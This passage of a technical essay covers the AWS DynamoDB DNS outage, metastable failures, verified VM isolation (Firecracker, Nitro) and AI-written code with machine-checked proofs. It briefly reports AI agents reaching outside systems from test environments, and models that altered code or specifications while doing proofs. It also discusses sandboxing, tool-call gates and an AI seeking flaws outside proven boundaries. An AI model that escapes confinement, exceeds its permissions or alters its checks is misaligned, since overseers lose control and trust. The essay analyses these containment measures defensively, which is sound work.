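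Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through DynamoDB's various addresses one by one. When it has finished, it deletes any plans that are much older than the one it has just applied. On 19 October, two Enactors, here called A and B, got in each other's way. The plan numbers are only illustrative:

1. A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the current one and starts to apply it.
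2. A falls behind, because only one Enactor at a time can update an address and A keeps finding the address locked.
3. The Planner writes many newer plans. B applies plan 145 to every address and starts its clean-up.
4. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check is long out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, because it is so much older than plan 145.

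The main address now pointed to a plan that no longer existed, so anyone who looked up that address got a valid reply with no IP addresses in it.

The next plan should have repaired this quickly. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why it didn't in a talk at AWS's conference that December. Kazuya published an automatically generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Every update also wrote a rollback record pointing to the previously active plan, so that operators could quickly return to it. Both changes were in a single transaction, so Route 53 made either both or neither. Since the active plan was gone, the code couldn't write the rollback record, and every repair failed. Engineers had to restore the records themselves, and many of their tools relied on the Enactors.

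### From three hours to fourteen

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What failed |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | New connections to DynamoDB |
| 2:25 am to 10:36 am, with some connection problems until 1:50 pm | Launches of new virtual machines on EC2, AWS's computing service |
| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Connections through some Network Load Balancers, which AWS customers use for their own traffic |

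DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half. EC2 was affected because its management software keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. These leases slowly expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished. It then requeued the failed attempts, which added to the backlog. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. After several attempts to fix it, they reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the management software, which emptied the queues.

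New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog in another system left many of them without a working network connection at first. The load balancers' health checks alternately failed and passed on machines that were otherwise fine, so the software kept removing load balancer capacity and putting it back. This overloaded the health checks and triggered an automatic failover that took even more healthy capacity out of service, until engineers switched the failover off.

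### Two reconstructions with a model checker

Within days of AWS's summary, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a small model of the DNS system for the model checker Spin. It has one Planner, two Enactors and variables for the current plan, the deleted plans and whether DNS still works. Younas asked Spin to check that

always (current_plan > 0 → NOT deleted[current_plan])

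or, in words, that nobody ever deletes the plan in use. Spin found a violation. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, but leaves plan 3 because it isn't old enough. The slower one then applies plan 3. When the faster one resumes its clean-up, it deletes plan 3 and DNS goes down.

Murat Demirbas, a researcher at MongoDB, modeled the race condition in TLA+. He writes in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* that he asked ChatGPT for a first translation, which treated everything an Enactor does as one uninterruptible step. No race can occur in such a model, so the checker would have found the system safe. The race appeared when Demirbas split the step into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. In his trace, the slow Enactor's plan survives one clean-up because it is still recent enough. The fast Enactor then applies another plan, the slow Enactor overwrites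 it with its older one, and the next clean-up deletes that older plan while it is in use.

Both men knew what they were looking for. Younas says his model benefits from hindsight. He first wrote a more roundabout property, and he thought of the direct one only after rereading AWS's summary, which says that the active plan was deleted. Demirbas thinks anyone familiar with concurrent systems could foresee the race. That is probably true for someone who already has the three steps written down, since deleting something still in use is a standard worry. It is harder to decide beforehand that this software deserves a model, and that the model should include a clean-up job and an Enactor that is dozens of plans behind. Howard said his team had considered an Enactor installing a slightly old plan, but never one this old.

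### What AWS had modelled

At first, outsiders didn't know whether AWS had ever modelled this system. When someone on the TLA+ mailing list asked whether the method could have prevented the outage, Andrew (2025) replied in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* that probably nobody outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the bug. Howard later said in his talk that DynamoDB's team had many formal models, but none of this system.

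After the outage, the team built a model in TLA+ with the help of Amazon Q and found that the original design was correct, but the code had diverged from it over the years. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a model made at design time would have missed the race because the race wasn't there yet. Such a model would have helped only if someone had updated it for every later change to the code.

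The team then had Q compare the new model with the code that was running that night. Some of the differences were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The engineers fixed the code, ran the comparison again and had the automation back in service worldwide by 28 October. Howard called this use of AI "game changing", and it could make models much less work to maintain. But a comparison by a language model doesn't prove that the code matches the formal model, and Howard stressed that people still have to judge the results.

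### Correct parts, incorrect whole

Suppose AWS had proved three statements about the Enactors:

- An Enactor starts on a plan only if the plan is newer than the one in use at that moment.
- An Enactor keeps trying until it has applied its plan to every address.
- A clean-up deletes only plans that are much older than the one its Enactor has just applied.

By AWS's account, none of these was violated before the record became empty. Suppose plan c is in use, and an Enactor that has just applied plan n deletes every plan numbered below n − 20. This is safe only if c is at least n − 20. But an Enactor with plan m checks that m > c when it starts and sets c to m only when it writes, and other Enactors can apply any number of newer plans in between. If it writes plan 110 just after another Enactor has applied plan 145, the clean-up deletes every plan below 125, including plan 110, which is now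 in use.

The clean-up assumed something about the other Enactors that they didn't guarantee. If engineers write down such assumptions and prove that the other parts satisfy them, they can combine proofs about the parts into a proof about the whole system. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would make c rise steadily and remove this race. But operators also need to return to older plans, which lowers c, so the clean-up would still need a rule never to delete the plan in use.

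Surfing Complexity lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the redundant Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Engineers had added each to make the system more reliable or easier to understand.

### Failures that outlast their cause

EC2's lease problems continued after DynamoDB recovered. This is characteristic of a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the trigger is gone. Brooker (2021) quotes the researchers who described such failures in 2021. They consider the feedback loop that sustains the failure to be its root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop.

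Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, give the example of a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to 5, but the server doesn't recover during the remaining half hour.

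A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server works at full speed on requests that clients have already given up on. If clients send every request six times, 5 requests per second become 30, three times what the server can handle, and the queue stays full. When the queue holds only 35 requests, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time and the simulated server recovers.

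During the failure, the server still handles 10 requests per second and the clients still retry when they get no answer, as they should. A proof of either fact would remain valid throughout. Brooker and Desai add that this kind of failure doesn't fit neatly into the two kinds of property that engineers usually check in models of distributed systems, that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually does. Whether the server recovers depends on quantities such as the queue's length and how long the clients wait for an answer, which a model of the protocol alone would normally omit.

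Huang (2022), in slides for the study *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describes a search of more than 600 public incident reports that found 21 metastable failures. They most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and engineers' errors triggered about 45 percent of them.

A proof can rule out metastable failures if it covers the system's components together. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace these failures to components that disturb one another as each tries to recover from a shock. They propose changing which work the system does first. In their version of the retry example, the failure disappears if the server answers original requests before retries. They also studied an incident at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept oscillating, and designed a new cluster manager that they proved would settle down again.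 The proof covers every shock that a specified adversary can cause, so they didn't need to know the fault in advance. However, someone still has to specify the adversary, and a shock outside that specification could start the same loop.

AWS is some way from such proofs for its own cloud. Five months before the outage, Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work there, called predicting metastable failures an open problem. They had simulated at most three interdependent services. Even in their small example, retries made up a 20 percent higher share of requests on real infrastructure than in the simulator, and they were still looking for the reason.

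### Where verified systems fail

The DynamoDB outage is a single case involving software that nobody had verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that did have machine-checked proofs: IronFleet and Verdi, which keep copies of a program's state consistent across several servers, and Chapar, a key-value store. The researchers read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and file system during tests, and checked each system for bugs they had found in the others.

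They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers had disabled its protection against running a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that any program was correct if the prover had crashed |

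They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of looking. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the result suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered, and that the remaining bugs were concentrated at the boundaries of those parts.

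One of Verdi's bugs resembles the trouble with the slow Enactor. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of memory for nested function calls while listing the missed requests. A recovering server could crash the others one after another this way. The function that failed had been generated from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the places where they found the bugs. Still, their results and the AWS outage both suggest that the risk remaining after a proof lies in whatever the proof leaves out. In a cloud with hundreds of services, that includes most of the ways the services affect one another.

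### If an AI agent ran these systems

A company that wanted an AI agent to manage something like DynamoDB's addresses would have to model at least four kinds of interaction:

- the delay between the agent's reading the state of the system and acting on it
- other agents and automatic jobs that change the same records in the meantime
- timeouts, retries and health checks that react to the agent's actions
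- services that depend on the one being changed, and how they recover

The first is particularly relevant to language models, which may spend minutes reasoning about a situation that has already changed, as Enactor A relied on an outdated check. A gate that examined each tool call separately would not have prevented the outage, because applying a plan and deleting old plans are both legitimate, and only their order caused harm.

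The formal model can treat the agent as a process that may take any permitted action at any time, so, as with the gate around tool calls, nobody would have to model how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent's permissions are broad, however, the checker will immediately find that the agent can delete the address record, which the company already knew. The company would then have to narrow the permissions or assume, without being able to prove it, that the agent behaves sensibly.

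AI can help people think of properties to check, and Howard's team worked out many of theirs with Q. But Q identified a failure at 6:49 as the first one, although the outage had begun at 6:48, so it had found an effect rather than the cause. ChatGPT's faulty translation is more worrying, because the model checker would have approved it. Newer AI models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a clean result from the checker looks the same whether the system is safe or the formal model omits the danger.

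Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for properties missing from a specification. It disables pieces of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't cover what those pieces did. The tool would have exposed IronFleet's gap, but it can't reveal a safeguard that nobody wrote, such as a check that the clean-up isn't deleting the plan in use.

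Some protections work even if nobody foresaw the particular failure. After the outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. On the night of the outage, engineers switched off the DNS automation in every region, and the existing records stayed in place. DynamoDB could run like this for days because its team adds capacity long before it is needed. An AI operator could work under similar limits, with a cap on how much it may change at once and a switch that keeps the last working configuration in place. But such limits can also hinder repairs. EC2 recovered only after engineers throttled its incoming work and restarted machines that manage its servers, and cautious rules might well have forbidden an agent to do either.

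## Virtual-machine isolation for code that AI writes and runs

A coding agent often writes a program and runs it within seconds, before anyone has read it. AWS's solvers can't analyse arbitrary programs the way they analyse access policies, so AWS runs agent-written programs in virtual machines, which are meant to keep them from affecting anything else on the same server. AWS engineers have proved parts of this isolation correct, and those proofs don't depend on who wrote the program.

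### How a virtual machine confines a program

A virtual machine works like a separate computer with its own operating system but shares a physical server with other virtual machines. Engineers call everything inside it the guest. The guest runs directly on the processor but in a restricted mode. Whenever the guest uses a memory address, the processor translates the address twice. The guest's operating system controls the first translation. Software outside the virtual machine, called the hypervisor, controls the second, which determines which part of the server's memory the guest reaches.

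Suppose two virtual machines each have a page 5 of memory. The hypervisor's table for the first machine maps page 5 to page 105 of the server's memory, and its table for the second maps page 5 to page 905. The first machine can't reach page 905, because none of its addresses map there. If it uses an address that isn't in its table, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor.

A guest also needs a disk and a network connection, which software outside the virtual machine can imitate. This software reads the guest's requests from memory and carries them out. A hostile guest can put any data in those requests, so a bug in the code that reads them may let the guest escape.

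Firecracker, AWS's open-source program for running small virtual machines, offers only a few such devices, which keeps this code short. It relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, for the memory tables and the restricted mode. AWS has used Firecracker since 2018 for Lambda, a service that runs customers' functions on demand. According to AWS, AgentCore also gives each agent session its own small virtual machine and destroys it when the session ends.

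Containers, a common alternative, share the server's operating-system kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run AI-written code. In e2b, the Firecracker process made 13 kinds of request to the server's kernel, both on a trivial task and on a Python program that loaded data-analysis libraries. In Daytona, which uses containers, the figures were 57 and 62. Fewer kinds of request leave an attacker fewer places to look for a bug, though the count doesn't show how many bugs there are.

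### What Kani checks in Firecracker

Kani is a model checker that works directly on code in Rust, the language of Firecracker, and leaves the program's inputs open.

For example, suppose a guest with M bytes of memory asks its disk device to copy n bytes to address a. The device might check that a + n ≤ M. But if the program stores numbers in 64 bits, sums wrap around at 2<sup>64</sup>. With a = 2<sup>64</sup> − 100 and n = 200, the sum comes out as 100, so the check passes even though a is far outside the guest's memory. Random tests would almost never try such an address, but a model checker can find it.

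Kani (2022) applies the tool to Firecracker's real disk device and checks that the device obeys a simple rule from virtio, the standard for such devices, when it reads guest requests that "may be invalid or malicious". In 2023, AWS extended this work to the security boundaries in Firecracker's code. Kani (2023) describes the targets as "safety-critical properties in core components".

These proofs cover selected properties of parts of Firecracker but not KVM, which is part of Linux. They therefore don't fully establish Brooker and Desai's claim that the boundary holds whatever the guest attempts. Firecracker has also had security flaws, including one that Anthropic reported and AWS (2026) disclosed in an optional method of connecting devices to the guest. The default method was unaffected.

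### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has proved much more about the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps EC2 customers' virtual machines isolated from one another. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor used to do this work alongside device drivers and business logic, which made it too complicated to verify. AWS therefore moved the isolation into a small new component. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one. As with the language model behind AgentCore's gate, nobody has to prove that the hypervisor's requests are sensible.

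Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that the engine was generally available on all servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. InfoQ (2026) covered the launch in June. The engineers used Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* puts the model and proofs at 330,000 lines, up from about 260,000 in the announcement six months earlier. They establish four main results:

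- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification requires. If a running virtual processor tries to switch itself on, for example, the engine must return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged.
- **No crashes or memory errors.** Each verified operation finishes, and it never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.
- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine don't change the private state of another.
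- **Confidentiality.** An observer learns nothing about a guest's private state except through permitted channels.

Confidentiality is the hardest of these to state precisely. Let s ~ t mean that an observer can't tell state s from state t. The engineers proved, roughly, that every step preserves this relation:

s ~ t → step(s) ~ step(t)

Amazon Science gives the example of two machines, each with a public and a private register. Suppose both public registers contain 0, while the private register contains 0 in machine A and 1 in machine B. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Now both machines run the instruction "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1". The public register still contains 0 in A but now contains 1 in B, so the observer can work out the private value. The theorem rules out such leaks in the operations it covers.

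The proofs appear to cover most of the Nitro Isolation Engine's operations, but not all. A conference abstract by the proof team, Chong, Dockins and colleagues, says that they include the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management and part of the handling of memory faults. The team had yet to cover the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and the virtual interrupt controller, which signals events to a guest. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, had earlier announced that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but the later and more detailed abstract is safer to rely on. Saidi's phrase "first formally verified cloud hypervisor" therefore somewhat overstates the result, because the proofs cover most of one component rather than the whole hypervisor.

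The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Until then, outsiders have to take much of the verification on trust, although AWS has published the general proof library it uses.

### Why the author of the confined program doesn't matter

These proofs are the best evidence in AWS's record for the optimistic reading. AWS rents virtual machines to strangers, so its engineers had to assume that any of them might be running an attack. The integrity theorem has roughly this form:

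for every program p in machine 1, and every sequence of covered operations, the private state of machine 2 stays the same

The theorem applies to a program p regardless of who wrote it or why, so it covers programs written by a careless student, a criminal or an AI model. It would also cover a program too complicated for any person to understand.

Unlike an AI-written authorization engine, an AI-written program inside a verified virtual machine doesn't need its own proof, because AWS proved the machine's isolation before the program existed. This also helps with AIs that try to exploit the proof checker, since they don't submit any proofs to it.

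The specification also carries over to code that AI writes. One virtual machine must not read or change another's private memory, whether the program inside produces a sales report or plays chess, so nobody has to define good behaviour for that program. A gate on tool calls, by contrast, needs new rules for each job.

An attacker's skill makes no difference within the mathematical model, but an AI model that is good at finding security flaws would look for them outside it, in the unproved code and the hardware. The assumptions about those parts therefore matter more as AI becomes more capable. The Nitro theorems also apply only between virtual machines. If a company runs two agents inside one rented machine, the theorems don't protect either agent from the other.

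### Leaks through the processor

The two-register example also shows what such a proof may miss. Suppose the machines instead run "if the private register is 1, do a long calculation and throw away the result". Both public registers still contain 0, so s ~ t holds afterwards. But B takes longer than A, so anyone who times them can tell which machine has the 1. If the mathematical model doesn't include time, the proof is still correct but doesn't rule out this leak.

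AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* illustrates a side channel with a program that compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find the password character by character by timing guesses.

Processors have subtler side channels because they predict what a program will do next and start working on it early. An attacker can sometimes make this early work use a secret to choose which entry of a table to load. The processor discards the result when the prediction proves wrong, but the entry stays in its fast memory, the cache. The attacker then times a read of each entry, and the fastest one reveals the secret. The attacker's program never reads the secret directly, so the memory tables that separate virtual machines may not prevent this.

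When Agache, Brooker and colleagues described Firecracker's design in *Firecracker* (2020), they wrote that one workload must not be able to "access, or infer" another's data. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested the second part. They ran known demonstration attacks on a server with an Intel Skylake processor, both inside Firecracker machines and directly on the server:

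- With the kernel's defences off, one variant of an attack called Medusa leaked data between Firecracker machines but did not work without them. Weissman and colleagues think the way virtual machines handle memory addresses is responsible.
- Disabling the processor's ability to run two threads on one core, which AWS recommended, did not stop this variant. A Linux setting on the server did, but AWS's instructions didn't mention it. Most versions of Linux switch it on by default.
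- Some variants of another attack, Spectre, leaked data between machines even with the recommended defences on. One type still worked when the two machines took turns on a single hardware thread.

They concluded that Firecracker itself adds almost no protection against such attacks and that AWS had overstated its security. AWS agreed that Firecracker depends on processor updates and secure operating systems for this protection, and planned to revise its instructions. It said that its own services were not affected because they had additional defences. The tests don't contradict that, since the researchers used their own server, victim programs written for demonstrations and, for the Spectre attacks between machines, a setup with one common defence turned off. But the tests show that a company can follow the published instructions for Firecracker and still be vulnerable to leaks.

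EC2's stronger defence is to avoid sharing. Most EC2 machines have processor cores to themselves for as long as they run, so they never share the caches inside a core. Some cheaper types take turns on the same core, and AWS clears the leftover data at each switch. Some machines also share a larger cache further from the cores. AWS's precautions are sensible, but none of the theorems it lists for the Nitro Isolation Engine is about timing.

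In 2025, researchers tested whether old processor flaws could still be combined into a new attack, which they called L1TF Reloaded. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that they ran it on dedicated servers at AWS and Google Cloud. They argued that providers had fixed each flaw separately without removing the common cause. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports that on AWS the attack exposed only non-sensitive data belonging to the server, and Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data was not at risk. This is evidence in favor of EC2's design, but it comes from only one attack.

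Engineers can prove claims about timing if their model includes it. AWS did this for s2n-tls, its software for encrypted connections, and proved that secrets have a negligible effect on how long certain operations take. Doing the same for a whole processor would be far harder, because the model would need to describe the processor's caches and how it predicts which instructions to run next.

### The rest of the server and its settings

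These proofs also leave out much of what a server contains. On EC2, separate devices called Nitro Cards handle networking and storage, as AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains. They keep most of this work away from the main processor, which limits the damage a guest can do there, but the theorems about the isolation engine don't show that the cards work correctly. The listed theorems also don't guarantee that a virtual machine gets to run. The unverified hypervisor still schedules virtual machines, so a fault in it could stop an agent's work without breaking confidentiality or integrity.

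Settings matter most for companies that run their own sandboxes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the default version of Firecracker in e2b's self-hosted product had not changed for 399 days. Even a same-day fix for a flaw in Firecracker doesn't help a company whose sandbox still installs last year's version. Another product, Arrakis, let programs inside its virtual machines use the interface for creating further virtual machines, which gives an attacker more code to probe. A proof about the latest source code would not reveal either problem.

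### An isolated agent with a database password

Suppose a shop asks an agent to write its monthly sales report. The agent runs in a perfectly isolated virtual machine, with no side channels or hypervisor bugs, and can connect only to the shop's database. To save time, an engineer has given it the password that the shop's website uses, which lets the agent read and change every table.

The agent finds what look like duplicate orders and writes a program to remove them, but the program's test for duplicates is wrong:

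1. The program sends a delete command over the one connection it may use.
2. The database checks the password and finds that its holder may delete orders.
3. The database deletes 40,000 genuine orders.

The isolation worked throughout, even if the database runs in another virtual machine on the same server. In that case, the other machine's private memory has changed, but the database's own software changed it in response to a command it accepted. The integrity theorem only rules out direct changes to that memory by the agent's machine.

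Perfect isolation guarantees that

effects outside the machine ⊆ effects that its permitted connections and credentials allow

The proof establishes that a virtual machine's access stays within its permissions, but an engineer sets those permissions. If a shop's engineer gives AI-written code access to the shop's database, the Nitro Isolation Engine can't narrow that access, because it has no specification of what the shop wants from its database.

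| What the isolated program can use | Worst direct effect outside the machine |
|---|---|
| No connection | None |
| The database, with permission to read sales totals | Overloads the database with queries |
| The database, with the website's password | Changes or deletes every record |
| The same, plus the open internet | Also sends customers' records to a stranger |

The shop should give the agent an account that can read only the sales totals. If the agent needs to do more, the shop should keep the password outside the virtual machine, behind a gate. Running Kiro in a virtual machine would not have protected Cost Explorer either.

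AI agents reached outside systems from test environments several times in 2026. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests for its cases, which suggests that access control failed rather than the virtual machine.

Even the safest option in the table, an agent without any connection, has a limit. The agent is useful only if someone takes its work out of the virtual machine. If that work is a program, and the shop installs it on its website with the website's password, the virtual machine no longer isolates it.

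## AI-written code delivered with a machine-checked proof

A shop that installs an AI-written program on its website needs some assurance about the program itself, because the website needs access to the shop's real data. An AI model can supply a formal proof with its code, and a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

The value of the proof depends on where the specification came from. A person may supply it, leaving the model to write only the code and the proof, but if the shop supplies only a request in English, the model has to write the specification too. The agent that deleted 40,000 genuine orders had a wrong test for duplicates. If it had also written a specification, it would probably have defined duplicates the same wrong way, and could then have proved that its program deletes exactly the orders that fit that definition.

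### Proving code against a given specification

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 6,861 tasks with ready-made specifications. Vericoding means generating code along with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", which generates code that may have bugs from a request in English.

In one task, the model has to write a function that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of digits, smallest place first. The specification defines the value of a list:

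- value(empty list) = 0
- value(x followed by rest) = x + 2 × value(rest)

It then requires that, for any two lists of zeros and ones, the result also consists of zeros and ones and

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

The lists [1, 1] and [1] have the values 3 and 1, so [0, 0, 1], which has the value 4, is a correct sum. But [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] is also correct, because extra zeros at the end don't change the value. A programmer who needs the shortest form would have to add that requirement to the specification.

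Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for a set of problems about very large numbers, and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

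The paper's headline figures are in the last column, and no single model reached them. The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs. Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver for much of the proof, while in Lean the model had to find the steps itself. Verus also requires proofs about the limits of machine numbers, such as overflow, which Dafny avoids by using integers of unlimited size.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than a year old and progress was already fast. For example, on an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the best result rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent with Claude Opus 4.1.

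Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the successful answers. About 9 percent had a specification that was too weak, and another 15 percent had one that a language model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the model had correctly solved a different problem from the intended one.

Results published in 2026 vary widely with the tool and the task. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked models to complete the proofs of 303 C functions. VeriFast checks how a program uses memory, and it needs detailed annotations about where data is stored. A 16-line function that adds an item to the end of a list needs 34 lines of annotations. Only 31.4 percent of the models' answers passed. In a sample of 50 failures, 94 percent of the errors came from poor knowledge of tools like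 VeriFast and few from general errors in logic, which suggests that better training or documentation would help a lot. The models also changed the code's behavior in about 9 percent of cases and its specification in about 8 percent, so anyone who orders a proof this way should lock the code and the specification beforehand.

An expert working with a model can do much better. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

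### A compression library rewritten in Lean

The best-known AI-written program with a proof is a version of zlib, a C library that a huge number of programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

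1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including Deflate, the compression method at its core.
2. This version passed the C library's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about it.
4. Claude began a faster version, with a proof that it behaves like the readable one. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote, in February 2026.

The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gibibyte (2<sup>30</sup> bytes) and any compression level,

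decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit comes from the way Claude wrote the proof, not from compression itself. The proof relied on a counter, called fuel, that limits how many steps a function may take, and Claude chose a data size that guaranteed the fuel would not run out. De Moura predicted that such artefacts would disappear. By June, the slides from Lean showed a new form of the theorem in which the caller chooses the maximum output size, and the equation holds for any data within that limit. Limiting output size is sensible for a decompressor because a tiny malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory.

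The theorem resembles the first equation for the small key-value store, that a lookup returns what the program last stored. It is a strong result, because a single wrong bit in any decompressed file would make it false. But a program that doesn't compress at all, with compress(data) = data and decompress(data) = data, also satisfies it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the compressed output is smaller than the input, or that any other program can read it. It also covers only files that this compressor produced, while a real decompressor has to handle files from other programs, including damaged or malicious files.

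Evidence on those points comes mostly from the C library's tests. De Moura writes that passing them confirmed "behavioral equivalence" with the original, but that claim is too strong because the tests try only a limited number of inputs. Checking the code against a formal description of the file format would give stronger evidence. Senjak (2018) wrote such a description for Deflate in an earlier doctoral project, using the proof assistant Coq. Deflate allows many compressed forms of the same data, so a specification has to define a set of valid outputs rather than a single correct one. Senjak notes that the formal description "can itself not be verified", since the official standard is an English document. He therefore tested it on a standard collection of files.

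De Moura says Claude needed "minimal human guidance", but he doesn't quantify it. In an interview with The Peterman Post, he mentions that Morrison started with a very complicated prompt. AI Engineer (2026), which summarises a talk by Pant, reports that the project took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. It also reports that the AI drafted the formal specification and wrote the code only after the specification had passed a check, whereas De Moura says the code came first and the theorems later.

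In both accounts, the proof is valuable because people chose a library with a public standard, a thorough set of tests and a requirement that fits on one line. The theorem refers only to the two functions and equality, so a reader can understand it without studying other definitions. The specification for binary addition is harder to review, because a mistake in the definition of "value" would change the meaning of the whole task.

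### Two bugs outside the proof

In April 2026 the researcher kirancodes had a Claude agent look for security flaws in the Lean zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes first removing all theorems and documentation so that nothing would reveal that the code had proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs, and also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

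It found no memory errors in the compression and decompression code that Claude had proved correct, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the library that unpacks ZIP archives, for which Claude had written code but no theorems. A ZIP file includes a number for the size of its contents. The code tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made it crash.

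The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes to leave room for a short header. If n = 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the 64-bit sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then reads the file's contents into that space, which is far too small. An attacker can sometimes use such a buffer overflow to take over a program. Kani checks for the same kind of mistake in Firecracker's disk device. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending.

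The runtime bug did not invalidate Claude's proof, because the runtime's correctness was one of the proof's assumptions. People had written the faulty runtime code and the AI had written the faulty archive code, but no proof covered either. The same was true of most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in human-verified systems. However, the search that found the runtime and archive bugs was short, and its tools were mostly designed to detect crashes and memory errors, so it was less likely to catch a decompressor that silently returned the wrong data for a file from another program.

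### Having the model write the specification

Most software has no one-line requirement like zlib's. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write specifications for 164 small programming problems in Rocq, the current name of Coq. One problem is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others where they are. A good specification has three conditions:

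- The output contains the same elements as the input.
- The elements at positions other than 0, 3, 6 and so on haven't moved.
- The elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order.

For the list [5, 1, 2, 3], the only correct output is [3, 1, 2, 5]. If a model left out the first condition, [0, 1, 2, 0] would also qualify, because two zeros are in ascending order. A faulty program could then overwrite the data and still come with a valid proof.

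Yang and colleagues checked each specification on concrete cases. It had to accept correct pairs of inputs and outputs, about 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of the 164 problems, or 28 percent. The test was too hard for this score to be very informative, because a specification also failed if a language model could not prove in Rocq that it accepted every correct pair. Even with specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the same Gemini model could prove all the correct cases for only 50 of the 164 problems, so 46 may be close to the highest achievable score.

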